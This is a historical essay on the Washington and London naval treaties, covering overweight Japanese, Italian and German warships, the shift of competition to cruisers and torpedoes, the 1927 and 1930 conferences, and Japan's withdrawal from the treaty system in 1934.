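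The *Myōkō* class is harder to judge. Its extra weight made the ships handle worse at sea and cut their range from 8,000 to 7,000 nautical miles, which suggests the excess was unintended. But Weapons and Warfare, a military-history blog and not a strong authority, reports that the Japanese naval staff added larger torpedo mountings and more living space during construction, knowing this would push a design already at the limit over it. Both explanations are probably partly right. The planned trial displacement, with two-thirds of the fuel and stores aboard, was 11,850 metric tons. The additions raised the plan to 12,350, and one ship of the class, the *Nachi*, came out at 13,338. On these figures, about 500 tons of the growth came from deliberate additions and nearly 1,000 from bad estimating.

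Much the same happened with the *Takao* class, where many components weighed more than the designers expected. Whatever caused the excess, the Japanese navy knew the real weights after the trials and kept publishing the old figures.

The Americans had a legal argument for adding the 3,000-ton protection allowance to the 33,000 tons permitted for each of the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. The allowance applied to "existing tonnage" in carriers as well as capital ships, and both hulls existed in 1922.

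The stricter reading seems better. The rule on protection restricts the reconstruction of "retained" ships, and it is a stretch to call a ship's first conversion a reconstruction. The drafters had also set 33,000 tons as an exception to the normal carrier limit of 27,000, and they could have written a higher exception if they had wanted one. But the Americans recorded their reliance on the allowance in a note to the official tonnage, so other governments could see the claim and object to it. The claim also let the United States count the pair as 66,000 tons instead of 72,000 toward its carrier total. That left another 6,000 tons for new ships, about two-fifths of the tonnage of the *Wasp*, the small carrier that the United States designed to fit the tonnage it had left.

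Japan could not have defended the *Kaga* this way. After it was rebuilt, the ship exceeded 36,000 tons, but Japan still listed it at 26,900. The *Akagi* reached 36,500 tons when it was similarly rebuilt, but that work ended in August 1938, when no treaty applied. Japan's battleships *Nagato* and *Mutsu* also gained about 5,000 tons each over their 1922 ratings, although the rule on protection allowed only 3,000. That comparison is rough because the old ratings followed Japan's own method of measurement.

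Some preparation for the treaty's end broke no rule, because the treaties limited the guns a ship carried but not the guns it could be adapted to carry. Japan's *Mogami* class carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest calibre that the 1930 treaty allowed on cruisers of its type. Its designers planned the ships so that the navy could later replace the triple turrets with twin 8-inch ones. The navy made the change from 1939, then used the old turrets on its new battleships.

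### Half a metre of draught

An extra 1,300 tons of steel was hard to see. The *Zara* was about 180 metres long and 20.6 metres wide at the waterline. If the hull's outline there filled 70 per cent of that rectangle, every 2,600 tons of added weight lowered the ship by one metre, so the excess 1,300 tons lowered it by half a metre. The fuel, which standard displacement leaves out, weighed about 2,300 tons and lowered the ship by nearly 0.9 metres. An attaché who read the depth marks on the bow correctly could not have known whether the ship was lower because of illegal armour or full fuel tanks.

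By the same calculation, the *Bismarck*'s whole excess of 6,700 tons comes to only about 1.1 metres of draught, because the ship was 36 metres wide and about 242 metres long at the waterline. Germany could therefore report the true length and breadth, which observers might check, and understate only the draught. British naval planners took the shallow reported draught as a sign that Germany meant to use the ship in the Baltic.

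Inspectors could measure a ship's whole hull in dry dock, which removed most of the uncertainty. In 1936 an aviation fuel explosion damaged the *Gorizia*, a *Zara*-class ship, and it put into Gibraltar for repairs. British dockyard inspectors found that it displaced far more than 10,000 tons. They discovered this by accident, more than four years after Italy completed the ship in December 1931.

### What the extra tons bought

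A cruiser needs roughly the same engines, guns and crew however thick its armour is, so a designer can use most of any extra weight for whatever the limit had forced him to cut back. If a 10,000-ton design has 1,000 tons left for armour, another 1,300 tons makes the ship 13 per cent heavier but can more than double its armour. The *Zara* class had three times the armour of the Italian cruisers before it, and no navy built a better-protected cruiser until the United States began the *Des Moines* class in 1945. Some of the weight for the *Zara* class's armour came from accepting a lower speed, not from cheating.

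Costlow quotes Asada's judgement that Japanese heavy cruisers were faster and more heavily gunned than American ones. Comparing the *Myōkō* with the *Pensacola* shows that only part of that advantage came from cheating. Each carried ten guns of about 8 inches, but the *Myōkō* was three knots faster, had twelve torpedo tubes to the *Pensacola*'s six, and was about 2,500 tons heavier. Roughly 1,600 tons of that difference was Japanese weight over the treaty limit. The other 900 was weight the Americans could legally have used but did not, because their designers had been too cautious about the limit.

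An excess of this size in battleships could have undermined the ratio. Under Lanchester's equations for ships of unequal quality, a fleet whose ships are 17 per cent better in both firepower and protection is as strong as a fleet with 17 per cent more ships. If every Japanese battleship had improved that much, Japan's 60 per cent would have been equivalent to 70 per cent. However, Japan built no new battleships under the treaty, so it could not gain this advantage.

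Overloading a hull also caused engineering problems. To save weight on the *Mogami*, Japanese designers welded the hull instead of riveting it and made the upper structure of aluminium. They still put too much weight high in the ship, which made it unstable, and firing the guns on trials cracked the welds. The navy had to fit bulges along the sides, which slowed the ship by two knots and raised its displacement to about 11,200 tons. The *Takao* class also floated lower and was less stable than its designers had intended.

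### Suspicion without protest

Foreign experts found the Japanese figures hard to believe. When British naval intelligence told the Royal Navy's chief ship designer in 1935 what Japan claimed for the *Mogami*, he replied that the Japanese "must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying". The experts' suspicions were hard to prove, however, because welding and aluminium did save weight.

The Admiralty also had doubts about Germany. *I Believe the Hun is Cheating* (Maiolo 1996) examines its technical intelligence on the German navy between 1936 and 1939, and the quotation in the title suggests that at least one person had firmly concluded that Germany was cheating. The blog Weapons and Warfare argues that British officials preferred not to look closely at the *Bismarck*, because proof might have forced Britain to cheat too and because trusting Germany was cheaper. This is the blog's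 interpretation, but it fits what happened after Gibraltar. The British had examined the *Gorizia* themselves, yet they made no public case of it at a time when they still hoped to bring Italy into the new London treaty.

It was also practical to stay silent about small breaches, because the Washington treaty set no penalty for them. A party could only ask for a conference or end the whole treaty, and no government would have freed Japan from the battleship limit to punish Italy for extra armour on its cruisers. An accuser would also have invited questions about its own ships. The Americans would have had to explain the *Lexington*, and the British the "legend" tons that had embarrassed them at Geneva.

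In the repeated game, countries gained from building overweight cruisers because the other signatories never responded. They didn't respond because the breach gave too small an advantage to justify ending the treaty.

### The mandated islands

A long dispute about Japan's islands in the central Pacific also involved suspicion without proof. After the First World War, Japan received a League of Nations mandate, the authority to govern a territory under international supervision, over Germany's former islands north of the equator. The islands were the Marianas (apart from American Guam), the Carolines and the Marshalls, and they lay across the American fleet's route from Hawaii to the Philippines. The mandate banned bases there, and the United States, which had not joined the League, secured the same ban in a separate treaty with Japan in February 1922. The Washington freeze on Pacific fortifications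 did not name the islands, and its clause on islands that Japan "may hereafter acquire" did not clearly cover them, since Japan already held them.

Neither agreement provided for inspections. Japan sent the League annual reports and turned down most American requests to send warships to the islands. Earl Ellis, an American Marine officer spying there while posing as a businessman, died in Palau in 1923. He drank heavily and probably died of that, though some Americans assumed the Japanese had murdered him. In the early 1930s members of the League's mandates commission asked about Japan's harbour works at Saipan, and Japan answered that they were for trade. In 1933 Japan announced that it was leaving the League, and it kept the islands.

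Postwar evidence largely supports Japan's denials that it was fortifying the islands while the naval treaty was in force. During the 1930s it built harbours and airfields there that its forces could later use, but it began most of the fortification only around 1939 to 1941, after the treaty had lapsed. Japan had little to hide on the islands, so by refusing visits it lost trust that it could have kept. It may have refused because visitors would have seen how weak the islands' defences were, a motive that Coe and Vaynman find behind other refusals of inspection.

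### The secrecy around the *Yamato*

Japan's largest secret project, the battleship *Yamato*, broke no treaty. Design work began in 1934, while the Washington treaty was still in force, but the treaty did not restrict design. The navy laid the keel at Kure in November 1937, after the limits had expired. The ship displaced more than 60,000 tons and carried 18.1-inch guns, far beyond what the treaty had allowed.

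The Japanese navy covered part of the dock at Kure to conceal the ship. At Nagasaki, where a private yard was building the sister ship *Musashi*, workers hung enormous rope screens around the hull, and a new warehouse blocked the view from the British and American consulates. Official papers listed the guns as 16-inch. American intelligence still believed well into the war that both ships had 16-inch guns.

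Japan concealed the size of the *Yamato*, but other governments responded anyway. In February 1938 Britain, the United States and France asked Japan whether it was building beyond the old limits, and Japan declined to say. The three governments took this refusal as grounds to use an escalator clause in the 1936 treaty, which let its parties exceed the limits if another state did, and raised their own ceiling to 45,000 tons. Italy and Germany had falsely declared 35,000 tons for the *Littorio* and the *Bismarck*, which gave other governments no such grounds to respond. Britain meanwhile designed its *King George V* battleships to a limit that neither country was keeping.

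### Cheating compared with withdrawal

Japan's twelve overweight cruisers and the rebuilt *Kaga* together weighed about 33,000 tons more than Japan declared. The *Yamato* and the *Musashi*, which Japan was free to build once the treaty had lapsed, together weighed more than 120,000 tons. Japan therefore gained almost four times as much tonnage by lawfully withdrawing as by declaring false weights, and gained it in the type of ship the ratio was meant to control.

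Japan ended the treaty because it objected to the ratio, and it would have objected even if no one had cheated. Costlow draws five lessons from the treaty, and none concerns cheating. He gives more weight to the reluctance of Britain and the United States to build the ships they were allowed, and quotes a historian who found that American naval construction did not keep pace with Japan's between 1921 and 1938.

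Cheating probably did the most harm after 1936, because the escalator clause could work only if governments knew what others were building. If Britain had been able to prove the *Littorio*'s true weight when the 1936 treaty came into force in July 1937, it could have sought a higher limit almost a year earlier than it did. That would still have been too late for the first *King George V* battleships, which British yards had begun that January.

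## How competition moved to ships the treaty did not cap

The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so a navy could build fifteen at the limit without breaking it, although a single cruiser 1,300 tons over was a violation. All five navies began ordering cruisers at the limit within about three years of signing, and the three largest spent the rest of the decade arguing over how many each could have.

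### The treaty cruiser

Most cruisers that fought in the First World War displaced 4,000 to 5,000 tons and carried 6-inch guns. The treaty's ceiling of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns suited two navies that already had or were designing larger cruisers. Britain had the *Hawkins* class, which displaced nearly 10,000 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns. The American navy, according to GlobalSecurity's *Treaty Cruiser*, had spent two years designing 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns and was convinced that nothing smaller was worth building for Pacific distances.

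The delegates meant the limit on individual cruisers to be a maximum, but it became a minimum too. An 8-inch shell weighs more than twice as much as a 6-inch shell and flies further, so a small cruiser that met one of the new ships could only run. The treaty also set no limit on total cruiser tonnage, so building smaller cruisers did not entitle a navy to more of them. *Treaty Cruisers* (U.S. Naval Institute, 1931), an article by an American naval writer, calls the result a type "no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although the war had given European navies no reason to want it.

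| | 8-inch cruisers laid down, 1922–1929 | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| British Empire | 15 | *Kent* (7, two of them for Australia), *London* (4), *Norfolk* (2), *York*, *Exeter* |
| Japan | 12 | *Furutaka* and *Aoba* (4), *Myōkō* (4), *Takao* (4) |
| United States | 8 | *Pensacola* (2), *Northampton* (6) |
| France | 6 | *Duquesne* (2), *Suffren* (4) |
| Italy | 4 | *Trento* (2), *Zara* (the first 2 of 4) |

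Of these 45 ships, 39 were designed for the full 10,000 tons or very close to it. The exceptions were Japan's first four, at about 7,100 tons, and the *York* and *Exeter*, which Britain built with six guns instead of eight to save money.

Japan laid down its first two heavy cruisers in late 1922, before the treaty was in force. Britain ordered five *Kents* for itself and two for Australia in 1924, followed by the four *Londons*, according to Readly's *County class cruiser* (2024). Congress authorised eight American ships in December 1924, but the yards did not start the first until October 1926. In April 1925 Hector Bywater, a British naval journalist, accused Japan of forcing the other signatories into a race. The Nelson Evening Mail's *British Cruiser Programme* (1925) reports that the Japanese navy called the charge sensational but confirmed that Japan was building 21 cruisers and destroyers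 while the United States was building none. By 1927, according to Jon Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the U.S. Naval Academy, Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction. That was 38 per cent more than the American total of 155,000, although Japan had 60 per cent of American battleship tonnage.

Treaty cruisers were not very good at a cruiser's work. A 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article describes them as too slow to catch a fast 6-inch cruiser, too weak to fight in the battle line and no better than cheaper ships at scouting. It argues that the Americans wanted them largely "because others have them".

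Still, the new cruisers added less tonnage than the treaty had stopped, and no cruiser could stand up to a battleship. The British, Japanese and American cruisers in the table had a declared total of about 335,000 tons. Hughes's opening offer had listed almost 1,080,000 tons of new capital ships for the same three navies to abandon. The final treaty spared a few of those ships, so cruisers replaced somewhat more than a third of the lost tonnage.

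### Geneva, 1927

In February 1927 President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to extend the Washington ratio to every type of warship. France and Italy declined, and the United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva on 20 June without preliminary talks. *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (Szudarek, 2014) shows from British cabinet papers that the Admiralty kept its plan secret to surprise the Americans.

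The plan was based on what the Admiralty thought each navy needed. It allotted five cruisers for every three capital ships, to scout for and screen them, and added more to guard merchant shipping, according to the length of each country's sea routes and the traffic on them.

| | British Empire | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the battle fleet | 25 | 25 | 15 |
| Guarding trade | 45 | 22 | 6 |
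| Total | 70 | 47 | 21 |

William Bridgeman, the British navy minister, asked for 70 cruisers totaling about 600,000 tons. Fifteen would be 10,000-ton ships and the rest smaller. Britain then had about 380,000 tons built or under construction. The Americans had proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain, and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan. The U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927) includes a proposal to count existing cruisers and destroyers together for a time, with limits of 550,000 tons each for the two largest navies and 330,000 for Japan. That suited the United States, which had hundreds of wartime destroyers but only ten modern cruisers in service.

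American officers wanted fewer, larger cruisers because they had few places to refuel, a problem made worse by the Washington freeze on Pacific bases. The U.S. Naval Institute article estimates that Britain, with bases along the main trade routes, could manage with 6,500-ton cruisers, while the United States needed 9,000 tons or more. American officers also wanted 8-inch guns on every cruiser, partly because Britain could arm its many fast liners with 6-inch guns in a war.

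No single tonnage figure could suit both Britain and the United States. On 5 July the Americans raised their offer to 400,000 tons each and said they would put 250,000 of it into 25 treaty cruisers. If Britain had matched those, it would have had 150,000 tons left, enough for twenty ships of 7,500 tons, or 45 cruisers in all. That would have met the Admiralty's figure for guarding trade but left none for the fleet. Seventy ships within the same total would have averaged only 5,700 tons.

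The British cabinet also doubted that equal numbers meant equal strength, because Britain would have to scatter its cruisers around the world while the United States could concentrate its own. Winston Churchill, then finance minister, argued that parity between a country "whose navy is its life" and one that kept a navy for prestige would give supremacy to the second. Ministers also foresaw a spiral in which the Americans would build 70 cruisers, Japan would ask for 50, and the Admiralty would then want more than 70. In 1921, Hughes had refused to set shares by need for much the same reason.

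Junior delegates nearly reached a compromise. Their draft of 12 July limited Britain and the United States to 550,000 tons each for cruisers and destroyers combined. It allowed those two countries twelve treaty cruisers each and Japan eight, and limited later cruisers to 6,000 tons and 6-inch guns. Five days later the British and Japanese delegations agreed on 500,000 tons for Britain and 325,000 for Japan, or 65 per cent of the British figure. But the Americans would not give up 8-inch guns, ministers in London would not write parity in small cruisers into a lasting treaty, and the conference broke up on 4 August. In a written answer in Hansard (1927), Bridgeman estimated that a 10,000-ton cruiser cost £730,000 more than the 7,500-ton type he had proposed.

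According to Hall (1982), an Oxford thesis on naval limitation, relations between Britain and the United States reached their low point after Geneva and the failed naval compromise that Britain made with France the following year. The compromise would have capped cruisers with 8-inch guns but not those with 6-inch guns, which Britain wanted in large numbers. In February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more treaty cruisers.

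### London, 1930

After the failure at Geneva, each government knew what the others could not accept, and Richard Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* argues that the conference helped prepare the way for the agreement three years later. Ramsay MacDonald, the new British prime minister, and President Herbert Hoover worked through much of the cruiser dispute before the next conference met. Britain lowered its cruiser requirement from 70 to 50 against the Admiralty's wishes, according to GlobalSecurity's *British Naval Policy*. The stock market crash of October 1929 gave both governments another reason to save money.

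The negotiators split cruisers into two groups by the size of their guns and gave each group its own total. The treaty text on NavWeaps sets these ceilings for the end of 1936:

| Tons | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
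| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

The United States could have more large cruisers and Britain more small ones. The Americans could also exchange each of their last three large cruisers for 15,166 tons of small cruisers, which carried 6-inch guns. Exchanging all three would have brought the American total to 541,698 tons, two tons below Britain's. The navies had never agreed on how to compare the two kinds of cruiser, so the diplomats apparently picked the exchange rate that made the totals almost equal.

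Japan got just under the 70 per cent that its navy had long demanded, though the treaty still caused a political crisis in Tokyo. In treaty cruisers, Japan was formally allowed 60 per cent of the American tonnage. But the Americans promised to complete none of their last three before 1936, so until then Japan's 108,400 tons would be at least 72 per cent of the American total, which would not exceed 150,000 tons. The Americans had arrived with plans for 23 treaty cruisers, and Britain cancelled three of its own, as the new British navy minister told parliament in a speech reported under the title *First Lord Explains*.

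The 1930 London treaty also extended the building holiday to the end of 1936. Britain and the United States each gave up ten capital ships that the old replacement tables had scheduled for 1931 to 1936, and Japan gave up six, for a total of 26. The three governments also retired nine old battleships, five of them British, three American and one Japanese, and so reached fleets of fifteen, fifteen and nine at once instead of by stages. France and Italy kept the right to build the replacements that the Washington treaty had allowed them to begin in 1927 and 1929.

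France and Italy stayed out of Part III, which contains the tonnages in the table. Italy wanted equality with France in every type of ship, and France would not grant it without a British promise of help in the Mediterranean. Because this left two of Britain's neighbours free to build, Article 21 provided an escalator clause. If a party thought that building by an outside power endangered its security, it could raise its own total by an amount it specified and explained to the other two, and they could raise theirs in proportion. If Britain added 15,000 tons of destroyers to meet a French submarine programme, for example, the United States could add 15,000 and Japan 10,550. No party needed the others' consent, and the shares stayed the same, but a dispute in the Mediterranean could lead to new building in the Pacific.

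### Weapons that used no tonnage

Japan had the strongest reason to improve whatever the treaties did not limit, because it expected to wear down a larger fleet before the main battle. By the planners' distance rule, fifteen American battleships arriving from Hawaii would have had the fighting strength of 9.9, against nine Japanese. If the Japanese sank two on the way, the other thirteen would have had the strength of 8.6. Sinking two battleships with torpedoes could therefore have helped Japan as much as the ten percentage points it had lost in the 1922 ratio.

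In 1933 the Japanese navy adopted the Type 93 torpedo for this purpose. It burned its fuel in oxygen instead of air and ran about 20 kilometres at nearly 50 knots, while the standard American destroyer torpedo of the later 1930s ran about 5.5 kilometres at 45 knots. Japanese crews also trained to attack in the dark, when a smaller force could get close. More than a hundred men died in August 1927 when cruisers collided with two destroyers in a night exercise, but the navy continued the training. In August 1942, off Savo Island near Guadalcanal, the Allies lost four treaty cruisers in one night to a Japanese cruiser force, including the *Canberra*, which Australia had ordered in 1924. Hoffman attributes such victories to tactics, training and weapons, not to the extra weight of Japanese ships.

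The treaties did not limit the number of aircraft, and bombers flying from land needed no carrier. During the 1930s the Japanese navy developed the twin-engined Type 96, which crossed the sea from Japanese territory to bomb Chinese cities in August 1937. In December 1941 Japanese naval bombers based in Indochina sank the battlecruiser *Repulse*, which the Washington treaty had let Britain keep, and the new British battleship *Prince of Wales*.

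Japan would probably have wanted some of these weapons anyway. Its destroyers had made night torpedo attacks on the Russians in 1904 and 1905, and poorer navies look for cheap ways to sink expensive ships. The treaties made the search more urgent. Japan's 1931 building programme added naval air units as well as ships, partly to make up for the limits it had accepted in London.

Navies also designed ships to fit the treaties' exemptions. Because Washington counted only carriers above 10,000 tons, Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 and laid it down in November 1929. Five months later the London treaty redefined a carrier as a ship built to carry aircraft "whatever its displacement", so the *Ryūjō* would count after all. Japan added a second hangar to carry more aircraft on the same tonnage, and the ship came out top-heavy and well over its planned weight. The London treaty exempted warships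 of 600 tons or less, and Japan, Italy and France all built torpedo boats to fit. One of the Japanese boats, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934 because it carried too much armament for its size.

The cruiser race moved to ships with 6-inch guns. Once its twelve 8-inch-gun cruisers were built or under construction, Japan turned to the *Mogami* class, and the United States answered with the *Brooklyn* class, which also had fifteen guns of about 6 inches and displaced nearly 10,000 tons. According to the 1931 U.S. Naval Institute article, a 6-inch gun could fire two or three times as fast as an 8-inch one, so at shorter ranges such a ship might do more damage than a treaty cruiser.

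### Did the treaty speed up naval aviation?

The best evidence that competition moved to other kinds of ships is the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. In 1922 the American navy had one carrier, the 12,000-ton *Langley*, and none under construction. The *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, battlecruisers converted under the treaty, joined the fleet in late 1927. Each could carry about eighty aircraft at 33 knots. In an exercise in January 1929, the *Saratoga* left the main fleet and launched a mock raid on the Panama Canal, which gave officers their first good look at what a fast carrier could do by itself.

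Without the treaty, the navy's senior officers would have spent the money for the two carriers on something else. Hoffman found that after 1922 the General Board ranked battleship modernisation first in its requests and carriers last. In his view the two ships "existed only because of treaty imperatives".

John Kuehn, a historian and former naval aviator, makes a broader case in his book *Agents of Innovation*. In an interview about the book (U.S. Naval Institute, 2009), he names three programmes that the treaty forced on the American navy: the rebuilding of old battleships, a mobile base with floating dry docks to replace the island bases the navy could no longer build, and the flying-deck cruiser. This was a 6-inch cruiser with a flight deck over part of its length, and the London treaty let navies fit such decks to a quarter of their cruiser tonnage. Pearlman (2010), reviewing the book,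 thinks Kuehn proved that the freeze on battleships made the navy stronger by 1941. The flying-deck cruiser is weak evidence for the aviation part of Kuehn's argument, since the navy never built one. The dry docks are better evidence because they show officers working around a specific ban.

The treaty capped carriers as well as battleships, and the *Lexington* and *Saratoga* used up almost half of the American carrier allowance. But Congress limited American carrier building more than the treaty did. By 1936, on Hoffman's figures, the United States was still more than 50,000 tons below its carrier limit, while Japan had almost reached its own.

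Britain is the hardest case for the claim. It led the world in carriers in 1922 and later converted two more large hulls, the *Courageous* and the *Glorious*. Yet British naval aircraft fell behind American and Japanese ones, largely because the air force controlled them until the late 1930s. The treaty probably brought the big American and Japanese carriers forward by several years, because it made spare hulls available and kept navies from spending the money on battleships. But how well a navy used its carriers depended more on who controlled its aircraft.

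### A narrow cap or a broad one

If Hughes had insisted in 1921 on the broad cap in the American draft, the quarrel over submarines would probably have prevented the agreement on battleships. Five governments signed the narrow cap within three months, while a broad one took eight more years and bound three of them. It also required a separate bargain for each type of ship, which left Japan with between 60 and 100 per cent of American tonnage, depending on the type.

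Starting with the narrow cap was reasonable, but the drafters could have also limited the nearest substitute, the 8-inch cruiser, before any navy depended on it. No navy had one at sea in early 1922. By 1927 dozens were being built, and each navy had war plans that used them. Even then Britain was willing to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to treaty cruisers alone, so a cap on that one type might have been acceptable five years earlier. The drafters could also have tied the review conference to events instead of fixing it for 1931. A clause calling a meeting as soon as any party laid down, say, its fifth treaty cruiser would have brought the governments together by early 1925.

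The information for such a trigger was public. When almost every new ship is exactly at a limit, or just under the size at which counting starts, designers are building to the rule instead of to a need. Another warning is a shift in orders towards a type with no cap on total tonnage, and so is a government's refusal to have a type counted, such as France's declaration of 1923. Bywater based his charge of April 1925 on Japan's building programme alone, five years before the governments agreed on a remedy.

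## How the system ended, 1930–1938

Competition in cruisers and torpedoes wore down the value of the ratio, but Japan ended it openly, by giving notice as the treaty allowed.

### The exit rules

Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. To end it on that date, a government had to notify the United States in writing two years beforehand. If none did, the treaty would continue until two years after one gave notice, so the limits stayed in place unless a government publicly acted to end them. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all five and required them to meet in conference within a year.

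The treaty released every country at once for a good reason. If only the departing country had been released, the United States and Britain would each have stayed under a ceiling of 525,000 tons while Japan built without one. The drawback was that four governments could lose a limit they were content with, and would have to negotiate a new one to keep any part of it.

No party could withdraw before the end of 1936. A government at war could suspend most of its obligations if it thought the war affected its naval defence, and the others could do the same if consultation failed. Japan never used this clause. Its army occupied Manchuria from September 1931 and its forces fought at Shanghai in early 1932, but it did not call either campaign a war.

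### The quarrel over the London treaty

The Japanese navy had in effect decided to leave the treaty system by July 1930, more than four years before its government gave notice. It was reacting to the 1930 London treaty, which gave Japan nearly 70 per cent of American tonnage in smaller warships but formally only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers.

By then the navy had two camps. The treaty faction ran the Navy Ministry and shared the late Katō Tomosaburō's view that Japan could not afford a race. The fleet faction dominated the Naval General Staff under its new chief, Katō Kanji. Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer traces part of the split to the officers' careers. Katō Kanji and his deputy Suetsugu had never held an important post in the ministry, while the ministry's leaders, Yamanashi and Hori, had never had an important tour with the fleet.

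The delegation in London split too. Its leader, the former prime minister Wakatsuki Reijirō, sent his most confidential telegrams in the ambassador's code to hide them from the admirals travelling with him, but the navy's codebreakers in Tokyo read them. The admirals cabled their own objections home without telling Wakatsuki. When a finance ministry official raised the cost of building warships, Rear Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, threatened to smack him in the face if he said another word.

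Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, who was acting navy minister while the minister was in London, accepted the terms on 1 April over the naval staff's objections. This turned a dispute about cruisers into one about the constitution, which gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy. The army and navy staffs advised him directly instead of through the cabinet. Hori thought the government should decide the size of the fleet because it involved the budget. Katō Kanji tried to appeal to the emperor to block the treaty, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, and the navy came to claim that signing it had violated the emperor's prerogative.

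Hamaguchi won, and Japan ratified the treaty that autumn. But on 23 July the Supreme Military Council, a body of senior officers, had formally told the emperor that the navy opposed extending the treaty beyond 1936. Hirohito had tried to get an assurance that this would not bind Japan at the next conference. Suetsugu wrote to Katō Kanji that the only course left was to force abrogation.

### Assassinations and a purge

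In November 1930 a young nationalist shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo station, and Hamaguchi died of the wound the following August. In May 1932 young naval officers killed another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, at his official residence. As leader of the opposition in 1930, Inukai had condemned Hamaguchi for overriding the naval staff. Inukai was the last party leader to head a Japanese government until after the Second World War.

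The next two prime ministers, Saitō Makoto and Okada Keisuke, were retired admirals who had worked for naval limits. Saitō had led the delegation at Geneva in 1927, and Okada had mediated between the navy ministry and the naval staff in 1930. But they no longer had allies inside the service. Ōsumi Mineo, navy minister from 1933 to 1936, forced Yamanashi, Hori and other supporters of the treaties into early retirement. New regulations in 1933 also gave the staff more say over the size of the fleet. In 1922 Katō Tomosaburō had been able to overrule the staff because he was navy minister, chief delegate and the senior voice of his service, but by 1934 the navy minister was on the staff's side.

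*Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) examines why the government accepted such a risky demand from its navy. The assassinations were part of the reason, since they had shown ministers what could happen to politicians who overruled the officers. The navy could also bring down a cabinet by refusing to replace its minister if he resigned. Okada's government was unlikely to survive a fight with the navy over the treaty.

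### The common upper limit

In July 1934 a meeting of naval leaders approved Ōsumi's policy of abolishing ratios, according to *Naval Policy*, a dispatch from Tokyo in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Japan proposed replacing the ratio with a "common upper limit", a single ceiling on total tonnage for all three large navies. It also proposed abolishing battleships, carriers and heavy cruisers, or cutting them as far as possible, arguing that these were the ships countries used to attack one another.

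Hirota Kōki, the foreign minister, played down the demand for equality. *The Chargé in Japan (Neville) to the Secretary of State* reports him as saying in September that Japan had no intention of building a navy as large as the American or British one. Hirota wanted an understanding that would prevent a naval race. *Japan to Act*, in Papers Past, reports that Saitō Hiroshi, the ambassador in Washington, even offered to discard half of Japan's navy in return for a common maximum.

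The Americans answered that they stood for equal security rather than equal armaments. Under the ratio neither country could safely attack the other, because by the planners' distance rule an American fleet with a strength of 10 would have only 6.6 when it arrived from Hawaii, against Japan's 6. If Japan also had 10, it would win that battle with 7.5 left. Hawaii would still have been safe from Japan, but the Philippines and the China coast would not, because they lay on Japan's side of the ocean. Equal fleets would therefore have given Japan control of the western Pacific, and abolishing the ships that could cross an ocean would have had the same effect and cost less.

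The three governments began preliminary talks in London in October 1934, with Yamamoto leading the Japanese naval side. To save Japan's dignity, Britain suggested dropping the ratio and having each government declare its own building programme for the next several years, after they had privately agreed on the figures. Japan refused because the figures would have been much the same as before.

Japan did not want to give notice alone and asked the other powers to do so at the same time, but none agreed. The Privy Council, which advised the emperor on treaties, approved the notice on 19 December. Naval headquarters sent the news by wireless to every squadron, and the Waikato Times' *Washington Treaty* (1934) reported great rejoicing. Saitō, the Japanese ambassador, handed the notice to Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, on 29 December, two days before the deadline for ending the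 treaty in 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he also assured Hull that Japan had no intention of "naval aggrandisement".

### What had changed since 1922

Money had been the strongest argument for a limit in 1921, but ten years later it was a much weaker one in Japan. Japan left the gold standard in December 1931 and began borrowing to pay for rearmament, and its economy grew quickly. The naval budget roughly doubled between 1931 and 1934 without causing the alarm of 1921. Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister behind this policy, had been prime minister in 1922 and had welcomed the Washington treaty for its savings. After he tried to slow military spending in the mid-1930s, army officers murdered him.

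Japan had accepted a lower share partly for the sake of good relations with the Western powers, and by the early 1930s it also had less to lose by spoiling them. In the 1920s about two-fifths of its exports had gone to the United States, mostly as raw silk. The Depression more than halved the price of silk, and in the early 1930s both the United States and the British Empire raised their tariffs. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, Ernest May calls the American economy the "great storage battery" on which the settlements of the 1920s depended.

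In 1922 the naval ratio accompanied the Nine-Power Treaty, which protected China's territory. Japan broke that treaty by conquering Manchuria. An American cable of late 1934, printed by the State Department's Office of the Historian, stated that Japan had a legal right to end the naval treaty but had acted illegally in China. The conquest also gave the fleet another purpose. Katō Kanji had argued in 1930 that only Japan's armament kept the Americans from settling the China question by force. A fleet that could defend the home islands was enough for Katō Tomosaburō, who wanted to avoid war with America, but not for officers who wanted to keep the Americans out of Asia while Japan expanded there.

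Officers also had less confidence that distance would protect Japan. Japanese spokesmen argued that faster and longer-ranged warships had brought rival fleets closer, and the American navy had spent the 1920s planning floating docks to replace the bases it had given up. If those changes halved the strength a fleet lost on the voyage to 5 per cent per thousand miles, an American fleet from Hawaii would arrive with 83 per cent of its strength instead of 66 per cent. Japan would then need 83 per cent of American tonnage to match it, more than the 70 per cent that its navy had once called its rock-bottom figure. No one could measure the true loss, so the ratio depended on an estimate and was bound to lose support as that estimate changed.

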